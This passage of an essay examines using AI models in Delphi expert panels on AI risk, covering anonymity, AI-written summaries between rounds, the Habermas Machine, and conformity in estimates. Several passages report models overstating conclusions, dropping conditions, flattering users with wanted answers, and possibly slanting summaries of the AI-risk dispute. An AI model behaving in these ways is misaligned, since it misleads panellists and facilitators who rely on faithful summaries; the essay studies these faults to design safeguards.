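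Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A Delphi panellist who expects confidentiality would need a stronger promise.

When the subject is AI risk, the company that runs the model also has a stake in the panel's answer. A panellist may want to criticise the company's safety testing, or may work for it or a competitor. The panellist may hold back because they cannot verify that nobody at the company reads the transcript. Switching to another leading developer's model would help little, since that developer has similar interests. Sceptics would have the same doubt about a safety charity that kept the transcripts.

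### Choosing protections

The available remedies protect against different people. Running an open model on the facilitator's own computers keeps the text away from AI companies. Rastogi and colleagues did this to score the politeness of posts, because commercial services record what users send. Their model was weak by today's standards, and its scores for the same post correlated at only 0.42 between runs. A small model may be enough to disguise style. *I Am No One* (2026) used one that can run on an ordinary laptop, and cut a standard measure of how well authors can be identified from 66 to 26. Panellists could use such a model before sending anything, so that not even the facilitator would see their original wording.

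A local model does not stop colleagues on the panel from recognising each other. Pseudonyms help a little, and they let people follow one person's argument and question its author. But a pseudonym kept throughout the study links more and more text to the same person, and Desai and colleagues found longer texts easier to attribute. Lermen and colleagues matched 67 per cent of 338 online profiles to real people after removing direct identifiers, although these people had linked their accounts openly and were probably easier to find than most. A fresh pseudonym for each question is safer but makes it harder to see whether someone's answers are consistent.

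Facilitators can describe panellists' expertise without naming them if they keep the descriptions broad. Suppose ten of thirty panellists work at AI companies, four of those ten test models for dangerous abilities, and one of those four also has a forecasting record. A comment labelled "works at an AI company" could come from any of ten people, but the full description would identify one. A facilitator could use only descriptions that fit at least five panellists, and check more specific credentials privately.

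Deleting identifying records limits what can leak later. The facilitator can store the list linking names to codes separately from the answers, use it to check who dropped out, and destroy it on a date announced in advance. The facilitator can also delete interview recordings as soon as panellists have approved their written rationales. But comments already published can't be withdrawn by deleting these records, and stronger AI models may identify authors whom current models miss. An honest consent form would therefore promise that the facilitator will not attribute answers to anyone, and warn that others may still guess who wrote them.

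## Who writes the summary between rounds

Once a facilitator has removed the names, panellists know one another only through the feedback they receive. A panel of thirty can easily write 45,000 words of rationales, and the facilitator decides which of those words the others will read. If the facilitator leaves out an argument, only its author knows it is missing, so the other panellists can't object as they could to someone dominating a meeting. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, note that the facilitator's framing and judgement influence the feedback panellists receive. Writing the summary gives one person more power over the result than any other step, and a language model can now do it in seconds.

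### Figures, reasons or both

Feedback can consist of figures, reasons or both. In the invented panel of nine, a panellist who had answered 20 per cent would learn different things from the figures and the reasons.

| Feedback | What the panellist at 20 per cent sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Figures alone | A median of 1 per cent, and quartiles of 0.2 and 20 | Why anyone chose a lower figure |
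| Reasons alone | Arguments for a higher and a lower risk | That five of the nine answered 1 per cent or less |
| Both | The figures and the arguments | Whatever the facilitator cut from the arguments |

Figures alone can show a panellist that most others see less risk, but not whether the others are right. If the panellist then lowers their estimate, the facilitator can't tell from the new number whether they sensibly deferred to people who know more or merely conformed. Experimenters have even shifted panels' estimates by showing them false figures.

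A summary that gives only reasons makes panellists judge each argument on its merits, but it hides whether one person or eight hold it, which is also evidence. Meijering and Tobi found that sharing reasons does not necessarily bring panellists closer to agreement. Sending both the median and the reasons gives panellists the most information, though a busy panellist can read the median and skip the reasons.

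Reporting the median and quartiles also makes the nine answers look like a single range of opinion, with our panellist at its edge, while listing them all shows two camps with nobody in between.

### How a neutral rule can erase a view

Suppose the five panellists with low estimates all give the same reason, that no past technology has come close to killing everyone. The other four each give a different reason: AI systems may learn aims their makers did not intend, governments may rush autonomous weapons into service, a model may help someone design a pathogen, and companies may automate AI research faster than they can check the results.

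A facilitator short of space might report only arguments that at least two people made. The summary would then include the sceptics' argument but omit all four arguments for a high risk, although 44 per cent of the panel hold them. Another facilitator might give each distinct argument one line, so that a low risk gets one line and a high risk gets four. Both rules sound neutral, and neither facilitator has misquoted anyone. A facilitator can avoid choosing a rule for its result by announcing it before reading the rationales, and can also state how many people made each argument.

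A summariser can lose a condition even more easily than a whole argument. Suppose the panellist at 25 per cent writes that companies will probably automate AI research without outside checks, and that with such checks the estimate would be 5 per cent. The summary reads, "One panellist puts the risk at 25 per cent because companies will automate AI research." A sceptic who expects strict outside checks will reject this, though the two may agree about what would happen with checks and without them. The summary omits the question of whether the checks will exist, which is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view of the larger one.

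The order and framing of the arguments can also favour one side. Gordon and Helmer presented the minority's reasons beside the majority's view but left out the majority's reasons, so readers could examine the argument for only one side.

### What language models leave out

Programs that summarise opinions had these faults before people used language models for the task. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes an "opinion smoothing problem", in which a program merges varied opinions into one sentiment, and warns that language models do not necessarily solve it.

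The largest test of whether models keep the limits on a claim is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models with the originals. They counted a conclusion as broader if, for example, a finding about the patients in a trial became a statement about patients in general. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in summaries by models than in summaries by experts.

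Asking the models for accuracy often raised the rate. On medical abstracts, DeepSeek's rose from 26 to 67 per cent, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4 per cent. The criterion was strict, since even a switch from past to present tense counted. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

Newer systems still overstate their conclusions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports by seven systems that search for documents and write up what they find. For each main conclusion, one AI agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion for overstatement, from 1 (none) to 5. Depending on the system and the set of questions, between 23 and 93 per cent of conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as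 materially misleading. Some conclusions joined findings that nobody had tested together, and others applied a result far beyond the setting that produced it. Overstatement was worse when the question asked which of two approaches was more promising, so "Which side has the better case?" would be a poor instruction for a summary of the AI-risk dispute.

The systems overstated conclusions partly because they had not read most of the sources they cited. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19 per cent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match each claim to the evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet. Either change alone helped much less.

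A Delphi facilitator can easily do both, because a panel's rationales fit into a model's input. Even at the improved rates, a summary with 40 conclusions would overstate five to ten of them. These rates are rough, since a human annotator confirmed only 62 per cent of the conclusions the scoring model flagged.

Models also tend to make new ideas sound familiar. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems whether anyone had already studied 40 questions taken from newly accepted research papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly classified 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied. Its ordinary answers stated this plainly for only 8 per cent, and usually described the rest as mostly answered by earlier work. Across the six systems, 34 of 43 claims that an earlier paper nearly answered the question were wrong, and the models rejected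 31 of those 34 when asked to check each paper separately.

If summaries of rationales have the same fault, one panellist's new argument could appear as a variation on an old one. Better models may not fix this, since Zyskind found that more capable models judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and ordinary answers. Changing the procedure helped more. Assembling the answer from the model's separate checks raised Astra's rate of plain statements from 8 to 95 per cent. A facilitator could similarly ask, for each pair of similar rationales, whether the second adds anything to the first before drafting the summary.

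*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on minority opinions. It tested 18 models on opinions from the US public. In one part, the models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Another model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions with unusual wording or reasoning also scored lower, by 0.03 to 0.04. For groups picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

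These gaps are small but consistent. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped, so a facilitator who protects only people with unusual estimates may still lose someone with an ordinary estimate but an unusual reason. The scores are uncertain because the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48.

Evidence is mixed on whether the order of the input affects a summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries matched the beginning of a text slightly better than the middle or end. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that the order of contributions affects summaries of public opinion, but the 18-model test found no meaningful effect. Shuffling the rationales and running the summary again takes little effort, so a facilitator can test for an order effect instead of relying on either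 finding.

The choice of model can matter more than the wording of the instructions. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what food shops must stock. All four were 93 to 96 per cent accurate at telling whether a comment supported the rule, but the average number of themes they found ranged from 137 to 237, depending on the model. Theme lists from two different models overlapped by 3 per cent on average, compared with 13 per cent for lists from the same model under differently worded instructions. Some of the difference is only vocabulary, since two names for one theme counted as no overlap.

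The models no longer disagreed deeply when they were given 17 categories drawn up by experts, but Najera and colleagues concluded that the categories had suppressed the disagreement without resolving it. A facilitator who gives a model a ready-made list of arguments about AI risk will get consistent summaries, but may lose every argument not on the list.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with an AI mediator aimed to write a statement that a whole group would endorse, which is not the aim of most forecasting Delphi studies. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the system, called the Habermas Machine, at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of the British public, mostly in groups of five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model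 drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked these statements and criticised the winner, and the system then wrote revised versions.

In 75 groups, a participant also acted as mediator and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The groups chose the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time.

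The groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in the first set of groups the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change.

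In that comparison, groups converged after reading a statement of common ground but not after reading other people's reasons. In an exploratory analysis, groups moved similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, so the cause may be this kind of mediation rather than anything specific to AI. A Delphi facilitator who circulates such a statement may therefore produce convergence without any new evidence.

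The AI's statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the written criticisms. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The weight also measures only how far a text leans towards agreeing or disagreeing, so a statement can give the minority its proportional weight without including any of its reasons. Outside raters saw no difference between the AI's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view.

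The team repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, and agreement rose again. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions, and the team found no sign that a slant in the AI's statements had caused these shifts.

Critics have focused on what the model is optimised for. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never proposed steering discussion towards consensus. Palomo Hernández objects that the choice of target, training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that seeking endorsement from a large group might produce short, bland statements. They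 suggest showing participants how the model has interpreted their preferences and letting them correct it.

On AI risk, the blandness could appear even in a group of two. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent could both endorse the sentence "Advanced AI may carry serious risks and deserves careful study", which would conceal the 400-fold difference between their estimates. A Delphi facilitator could still borrow the private criticism and the revision, as long as the aim is to describe the disagreement accurately rather than to write a popular summary.

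### Two trials closer to Delphi

In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) tested AI in an actual Delphi study. They randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels, which rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines. A statement passed if at least 75 per cent of panellists agreed with it. People rewrote the failed statements for one panel. For the other, an AI system read the panellists' comments, retrieved passages from a fixed library and drafted new wording with citations. Two researchers checked the drafts.

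| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the first round | 20 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Passed in the second round | 26 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| Net gain, out of the statements that had failed | 6 of 8 (75%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

Nello and colleagues conclude that AI helped a greater proportion of the failed statements pass after revision, but their counts show almost equal proportions for the two panels. The AI-assisted panel gained more passes because more of its statements had failed at first. The panels already differed by seven statements before any revision, so groups of 25 are too small to reveal a modest difference between the methods. The researchers also say that AI substantially reduced manual work, but they did not measure anyone's time.

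The trial measured only agreement, and a reviser can raise agreement by weakening a statement. More people will accept that regulators should "consider" long-term monitoring than that they should require it. A forecasting panel faces the same danger when a facilitator rewords a question, as Gordon and Helmer did with the control of heredity. The trial's reviewers made only four minor changes to the AI drafts, and three of them deleted a sentence that began with "However". In a summary of expert opinion, such sentences often state a condition or a dissenting view.

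Speed and Metwally's Human–AI Hybrid Delphi gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a larger role, as a source of evidence and an extra respondent. They first asked it to reproduce the conclusions of six published expert documents from sources available at the time. Their results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 conclusions, but their discussion section reports it on 84 per cent of 32. Both figures may overstate the model's ability, because the six documents were already public when Google trained it, and telling a model to use only older sources does not remove what it has learned.

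Next, six sleep specialists and Gemini separately rated 20 statements about insomnia, and Gemini agreed with the majority of specialists on 19. The exception was a statement about a newer class of sleeping drug, which Gemini endorsed without qualification. The specialists gave it mixed ratings and worried about the lack of long-term data. Speed and Metwally also found that the specialists drew on practical experience in their reasons and Gemini did not.

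Finally, they ran two panels of six senior experts on endurance and strength training. Neither panel had a second round, so the study can't show how experts respond to an AI-written summary. It introduced a useful category, "conditional consensus", for topics on which experts give different ratings but accept the same conditions. On strength training, 94 of 159 topics fell into this category. A panel on AI risk could use it when experts disagree about the overall probability but agree on what would happen with and without strict outside checks.

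But the category also gives the facilitator more power. One facilitator coded all the reasons and decided which disagreements the conditions had reconciled. Having a second person code the same answers independently would show how much depended on the facilitator's judgement.

### When the subject is AI risk

A model's training data may contain more arguments from one side of the dispute. People who fear an AI catastrophe have written about it at length, while many sceptics have written little because they think the danger is remote. A model might therefore expand a concerned expert's hurried note into a polished argument but leave a sceptic's equally hurried note as it is. It could also misrepresent the concerned side by replacing a new argument with the standard version from its training data.

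Zyskind found a related effect after removing the most relevant earlier paper from the material given to the models. Hedging fell by 47 percentage points among models that did not remember the paper, but by only 14 points among those that did. A model's prior knowledge can thus affect its account of the text it is given.

Models may also give users the answers they seem to want. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* lists both this and false consensus among the dangers of using AI in public deliberation. A facilitator who asks for "the main reasons experts are worried" has told the model which reasons to look for. It is safer to ask for the reasons behind each estimate, without mentioning who commissioned the study or what they hope to learn.

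The developer's stake in the panel's answer is harder to remove, and it could favour a high risk estimate as well as a low one. A high estimate can make AI companies' products seem more powerful, or support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. These motives are not evidence that any model's summaries are slanted, but a slant could arise unintentionally. Google staff ran both the Habermas Machine experiments and the Hybrid Delphi study with Google's own models, so independent tests would be more convincing.

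A facilitator can test a model for slant before the study starts. They could write ten pairs of rationales, matched for length, detail and confidence, and have the model summarise them. One rationale in each pair would argue for a high risk and the other for a low one, and each would contain one condition. If the summary kept nine of the ten conditions on one side and five on the other, the facilitator would have good reason to reject the model or change its instructions. Trying models from several developers would also help, although models trained on much the same text may share a slant.

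### What a model does better

Human facilitators get tired, may know some of the authors, and often have a view on the question. Outside raters thought the Habermas Machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion than the human mediators' statements were. A model can also read all 45,000 words for every draft, while few facilitators would read them more than once.

The greater advantage of using a model is that a facilitator can repeat the work. A model can summarise the same rationales again with no memory of its last attempt, which a person can't do. Three models, each given the rationales in three different orders, would produce nine drafts. If an argument appears in all nine, the choice of model and order made no difference to whether it was included. If it appears in only two, a person should read the original rationale and decide whether the argument belongs.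 Keeping the instructions, the inputs and all nine drafts would let an outsider check that decision later.

Models are less reliable as judges of which draft is best. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cautions that they may favour their own output, or whichever text appears in a certain position in the comparison. In the 18-model test, the ratings of ordinary language models had a correlation below 0.4 with people's ratings. The drafts may also miss some interpretations, even when taken together. When an annotator revised the labels for 40 of the food-shop comments after seeing the four models' labels, the revised labels often expressed an idea missing from all four models' labels. Panellists should therefore be able to read the original rationales alongside the summary, as in Saeri and colleagues' study.

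### Asking each author

The person best able to spot a mistake in the summary of a view is the person who holds it. Before the panel sees anything, the facilitator can send each panellist the model's account of their own rationale and ask them to approve or correct it. For the panellist at 25 per cent, the exchange might look like this:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original rationale | Companies will probably automate AI research without outside checks. With such checks, I would say 5 per cent. |
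| Model's draft | 25 per cent, because companies will automate AI research. |
| Author's correction | 25 per cent if companies automate AI research without outside checks, and 5 per cent with them. |

The author also needs to see where the entry will appear and which other rationales the model has merged with it, since a correct entry can still be lost in a group of vaguely similar ones. They can then ask for a separate line. With ten questions and a limit of 40 words per entry, each panellist has at most 400 words of their own views to check, which takes a few minutes.

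If a panellist does not reply, the facilitator should not treat the silence as approval. A short extract in the panellist's own words, marked as unconfirmed, is safer than the model's paraphrase, provided the extract does not reveal who wrote it. The facilitator should also count the corrections from each camp. If three of the four concerned panellists had to restore a condition the model had left out, and none of the five sceptics did, the model may be misreading the concerned panellists, and the facilitator should recheck all their entries, including those already approved.

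Some panellists will approve whatever they receive. To find out how many, the facilitator could announce beforehand that a few drafts will contain a deliberate mistake, then correct those mistakes before the panel sees the summary. If panellists catch only half of them, their approval of the other drafts is weak evidence that those drafts are accurate.

Authors can also misuse the check by adding arguments they have thought of since. A sycophantic model will include these, so the facilitator should compare each correction with the original rationale and hold new material for the next round. Each author checks only their own entry, so nobody has checked the balance of the whole summary. One panellist from each camp could read the complete summary before it goes out and report any argument that is missing or less prominent than the announced rule requires.

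## Why estimates move together

Even a summary that every author has approved can change estimates for reasons unrelated to its arguments. In most of RAND's experiments, Dalkey saw the spread of answers narrow from each round to the next, mainly between the first and the second. Panellists may have converged partly because they learned from one another and partly because they did not want to stand apart. Forced convergence is convergence produced by the procedure or social pressure, without new evidence or better reasons. It can look identical to convergence through learning in a table of results.

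### A pull towards the median

A simple rule describes how a panellist might respond to the group's figure:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (group median − old estimate)

The weight *w* is the share of the distance to the median that a panellist moves. A panellist with a weight of 0 keeps their original estimate, and one with a weight of 1 adopts the median. Suppose all nine invented panellists have a weight of 0.3 and the median is 1 per cent. The one at 40 per cent moves to 40 + 0.3 × (1 − 40) = 28.3 per cent, and the two at 0.1 per cent move to 0.37 per cent.

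| In per cent | First round | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Five lowest answers | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.37, 0.37, 0.44, 0.65, 1 |
| Four highest answers | 10, 20, 25, 40 | 7.3, 14.3, 17.8, 28.3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Highest minus lowest | 39.9 | 27.9 |
| Interquartile range | 19.8 | 13.9 |

Both measures of spread fall by exactly 30 per cent, as they would for any nine answers. The median stays at 1. The mean drops by more than a quarter because the worried panellists had much further to move. A newspaper that printed the mean would report that experts had become less worried, even though the panellists had learned only what the others think about AI and nothing new about AI itself.

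The direction of the pull, and so which camp appears to give way, depends on who joined the panel. If the panellist at 1 per cent declines and the facilitator recruits someone at 10 per cent instead, the median becomes 10 per cent. With the same weight, the two panellists at 0.1 per cent move to about 3 per cent, thirty times their first answer.

A weight as small as 0.21, applied in two successive revisions, would narrow the interquartile range as much as it typically narrowed on the 1964 panels. The narrowing alone therefore doesn't show whether Gordon and Helmer's experts were conforming.

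*Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) simulated panels that followed nearly the same rule, except that each expert moved towards the average of the nearest cluster of ratings instead of the median of the whole panel. The 20 simulated experts started with random ratings from 1 to 10 on 12 questions, then went through two rounds of revision. They had no reasons for their ratings, so any increase in agreement came from the rule. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 changed the share of pairs of experts who gave the same rating by 48 percentage points.

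The interquartile range changed by less than one point on the ten-point scale, probably because separate clusters can tighten without moving closer together. The invented panel would behave similarly if its members listened only to their own side. Suppose the five lowest estimates move 30 per cent of the way to their median of 0.2, and the four highest move 30 per cent of the way to theirs, 22.5. The interquartile range rises slightly, from 19.8 to about 20.6, although each group has become more uniform. A facilitator who looked only at the interquartile range would conclude that feedback had no effect.

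### Panels shown false figures

The clearest way to detect conformity is to show panellists an invented group median. They can't learn anything true from it, so any movement towards it must be conformity.

Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant gave a panel false feedback around 1970, in a Delphi study on the future of the University of Virginia's school of education. They told the panel that a goal it had rated low had received a high rating. The panel then rated the goal well above average.

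In an experiment published in 1975, 21 transport-planning students rated the importance of nine goals for a new road link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers altered the distribution of ratings for one goal, low construction and running costs, to shift its average markedly. They chose this goal because the students had largely agreed about it and would find the false result surprising. They showed the students the altered distribution without comments. In the second round, several students moved their ratings away from the true average and towards the false one. The organisers then fed back the real second-round ratings, and most of the effect disappeared in the third round, though the ratings stayed slightly lower than at the start.

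That recovery may mean that the students never changed their minds and returned to their real opinion once it no longer looked eccentric. Or they may have conformed twice, first to the false figures and then to the true ones. The experiment altered the figures for one goal in one class, and the students completed all three rounds of ratings in a single two-hour session, so it is weak evidence of how experts with weeks to think would behave.

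A 1977 experiment with US Air Force officers had a stronger design. Two groups of 30 officers answered the same 30 factual questions. Each group saw false statistics for a different half of the questions, so each served as a comparison for the other. The false statistics pulled the officers' answers towards them, and the effect grew with further rounds. A parallel study found the same for questions about values.

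Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. Unlike the officers, who perhaps knew too little about the questions to resist, these participants had more than enough skill to reach sensible answers alone. Most still moved towards the false group answer, and more rounds again strengthened the effect.

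The two experiments had different results for confidence. The misled officers became less sure of their answers overall, while most of the confidence ratings in Tolon's study rose. So if confidence rises along with agreement, a facilitator can't take that as a sign that the panel has learned something.

These experiments show that a bare figure can move people, including those who could have answered well without it, but not how much of the movement on an ordinary panel has this cause. Panels report real medians rather than false figures, and an expert who has spent years on AI risk has firmer views than someone guessing the area of a blob.

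### Who changes their answer

A single weight for the whole panel is a simplification, because the people furthest from the group tend to be the most likely to move. In another experiment from the 1970s, 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, saw the median, the quartiles and their own earlier answers. Among the most and least dogmatic members of the class, between 51 and 76 per cent of those outside the quartiles changed their answer in the second round, depending on the type of question, compared with no more than 30 per cent of those inside.

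Dogmatic people changed their estimates more often than the others, though the experimenters had expected the opposite. One explanation is that dogmatic people look for an authority, and the median was the only one available. In the second round, they changed less on questions about schools, where they could see themselves as the experts.

Adding reasons does not always make people more willing to change their answers. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same design as Belton and colleagues' test of reading load. Although two thirds of the answers shown contradicted the participant's own, participants changed at most just over one in ten of their yes-or-no answers. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more often, but initial confidence made no clear difference. Changes for the better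 did not clearly outnumber changes for the worse.

A yes-or-no question hides small movements, because someone who becomes less sure but still thinks "yes" more likely gives the same answer. This partly explains why so few answers changed. People also tend to give their own opinion more weight than advice from others, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In experiments where people received two, four or eight opinions at once, they heavily discounted those furthest from their own.

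That habit matters when estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. A panellist at 20 per cent may move towards a median of 15 per cent but dismiss a median of 1 per cent as coming from people who have not understood the problem. Panellists would then give the median less weight the further it was from their own estimate, and each camp's estimates would barely move.

Panellists may also hold out for other reasons. On a panel that assessed reforms to agricultural and forestry policy, the majority's view prompted people to change their answers, but those who gave extreme responses to the arguments in the feedback tended to keep their opinions. Representatives of interest groups were more persistent than other panellists. If AI-risk panels behave similarly, the people who change their estimates will mostly be those who don't react strongly to the other side's arguments and have no organisation's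 position to defend. A narrower spread may then mainly reflect the less committed members giving way.

### Conformity or learning

Critics charge that Delphi facilitators have mistaken convergence for consensus. Sackman distinguished authentic consensus, which people reach because new information and argument have improved their understanding, from a "bandwagon" response to statistics. Panellists know that the facilitator will publish the median as the group's best estimate, so Sackman argued that showing it to them amounts to telling them the correct answer. Sackman also cited Dalkey's finding that medians alone made estimates converge as effectively as medians with reasons.

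Sackman compared Delphi to a 1930s experiment in which Muzafer Sherif placed people in a dark room with a fixed point of light. A fixed light appears to drift when there is nothing around it for comparison, and Sherif asked people how far it moved. Their estimates differed when they judged alone but came together within a few sessions when they heard each other's answers, although the light had never moved. Delphi panels also tend to settle within three or four rounds.

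The dark-room comparison shows that people can converge even when they have nothing to learn from one another, but on most Delphi questions panellists do have something to learn. An economist can tell an engineer what a new factory costs, for example. The comparison fits a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 better than it fits most questions, because no outcome will correct the panel between rounds. Experts on AI risk do have evidence about current systems, though they disagree about how much it reveals about later ones.

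Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review of quantitative Delphi studies reached a similar verdict to Sackman's. It found no evidence that consensus comes from information spreading among panellists, and concluded that the main cause was pressure to conform, transmitted through the group statistics. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright (2011) argue that anonymity leaves some of this pressure in place. For example, panellists may treat a confident tone as a sign of status, even when it is a poor guide to who knows most.

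Defenders of the method can reply that moving towards the median is often reasonable. If nine people estimate the length of a bridge, and their errors are independent and typically the same size, the best estimate is the average of all nine. Each person should therefore give the average of the other eight a weight of 8/9. Someone who moves only 0.3 of the way towards that average has given the group too little weight. Bolger and Wright draw the same conclusion from research on advice, which finds that people usually change their opinions less than they should.

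The weight of 8/9 depends on the errors being independent. If the other eight have all read the same report and repeat its figure, they amount to one source, and the best weight is a half. Members of each camp in the AI-risk dispute share reading lists, training and colleagues, so a panel of thirty may contain far fewer than thirty independent judgements. A panellist who sees only the median can't tell how many there are.

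People may also change their answers because they have thought again. In three medical Delphi surveys, panellists gave 2,298 reasons for changing a score. The most common reason, at 23 per cent, was having had time to reflect. Another 21 per cent involved considering the question from someone else's point of view, and in about two thirds of those cases the panellist attributed this to seeing other people's scores. These reasons are self-reported, and few people would write that they had given in to the majority. Still, some answers would probably change if a facilitator asked the same question twice without showing panellists any other responses or information in between.

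Dalkey, Brown and Cochran's RAND experiment, reported in *The Delphi Method, IV* (1970), shows that panels can respond to evidence as well as to statistics about the group's answers. Two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions. When the researchers added a relevant fact to the usual median and quartiles, more people changed their answers and the answers became significantly more accurate. More detailed statistics about each person's position in the group brought no such improvement.

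Both sides are therefore partly right. The false-figure experiments show that panels can converge without information, but their response to the added fact shows that they can also use information when they get it. In most published studies, the facilitator recorded only the answers from each round, which are not enough to tell whether information caused the convergence.

### What would separate them

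A facilitator could randomly divide a panel into four groups before the second round. One group would answer again with no new information, one would see only the figures, one would see only the reasons, and one would see both. The change in the first group's estimates would measure the effect of reflection. Suppose concerned panellists lower their estimates by an average of one point when asked again, six points after seeing the figures and two points after reading the reasons. Most of the movement would then come from the figures.

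That result would still leave open whether the panellists had sensibly deferred or merely conformed. To find out, the facilitator could truthfully tell some of them how many others had relied on the same two or three reports. Panellists who treat the median as evidence should move less when they learn that its sources overlap, while those who only dislike being in the minority should move about as much as before.

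It also helps to ask panellists for the parts of their estimates. For example, a panellist might see an 80 per cent chance that companies will automate AI research without outside checks, and put the risk of catastrophe at 24 per cent without checks and 4 per cent with them. The overall estimate is then 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 4 = 20 per cent. Another panellist points out in a written rationale that several governments are drafting rules that would require such checks, and the first panellist lowers the chance of no checks to 50 per cent. The new estimate is 0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 4 = 14 per cent.

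A colleague who started at 20 per cent and moved 30 per cent of the way towards the median of 1 per cent would end at 14.3. The two revisions look almost the same in the results, but the first panellist can say which part changed and why, and the other parts have not changed. If a panellist's overall estimate falls but none of the parts change, the facilitator should ask why. Some people will invent a reason afterwards, so the parts need to be recorded from the first round.

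Panellists who revise their estimates without changing their minds may later revert. The organisers of the transport study noticed that the students who conformed most were among the least satisfied with the process. They suspected that anonymity had let some students give in on paper while keeping their original views. A facilitator can test for this by asking every panellist for a private estimate a month after the study, without showing the group's figures again. If panellists return to their first-round answers, that would suggest the agreement was superficial, though they might also have forgotten good arguments or read new ones.

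On AI risk, the facilitator should run these checks separately for each camp. If the concerned panellists change their estimates after seeing figures, while the sceptics change theirs only after reading reasons, an average for the whole panel would hide this difference.

### How thresholds and stopping rules create agreement

A pull towards the median gradually narrows the spread of estimates. To declare consensus, the facilitator needs a threshold and a stopping rule, and has some discretion over both. The table continues the invented panel for four rounds, again with a weight of 0.3 and no new information.

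| Round | Highest minus lowest | Mean | Within ten points of the median | Between half and twice the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 10.8 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 2 | 27.9 | 7.8 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Suppose the facilitator defines consensus as a given share of answers within ten percentage points of the median. If the required share is 60 per cent, the panel has reached consensus before anyone sees feedback. At 75 per cent it reaches consensus in the third round, and at 80 per cent in the fourth. If the answers must instead lie between half and twice the median, the panel fails even a 60 per cent threshold in all four rounds. A ten-point band is very generous for small probabilities, because answers of 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent count as agreement.

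Many facilitators instead declare consensus when the interquartile range is no more than two points on a ten-point scale. This criterion can miss a dissenting minority. If 16 of 20 panellists rate a danger at 8 and the other four rate it at 1, the interquartile range is zero, even though a fifth of the panel strongly disagrees. The range also depends on panel size. In Birko and colleagues' simulation, changing the size from 6 to 50 shifted it by up to about three and a half points, so a threshold that suits one panel may not suit a larger one.

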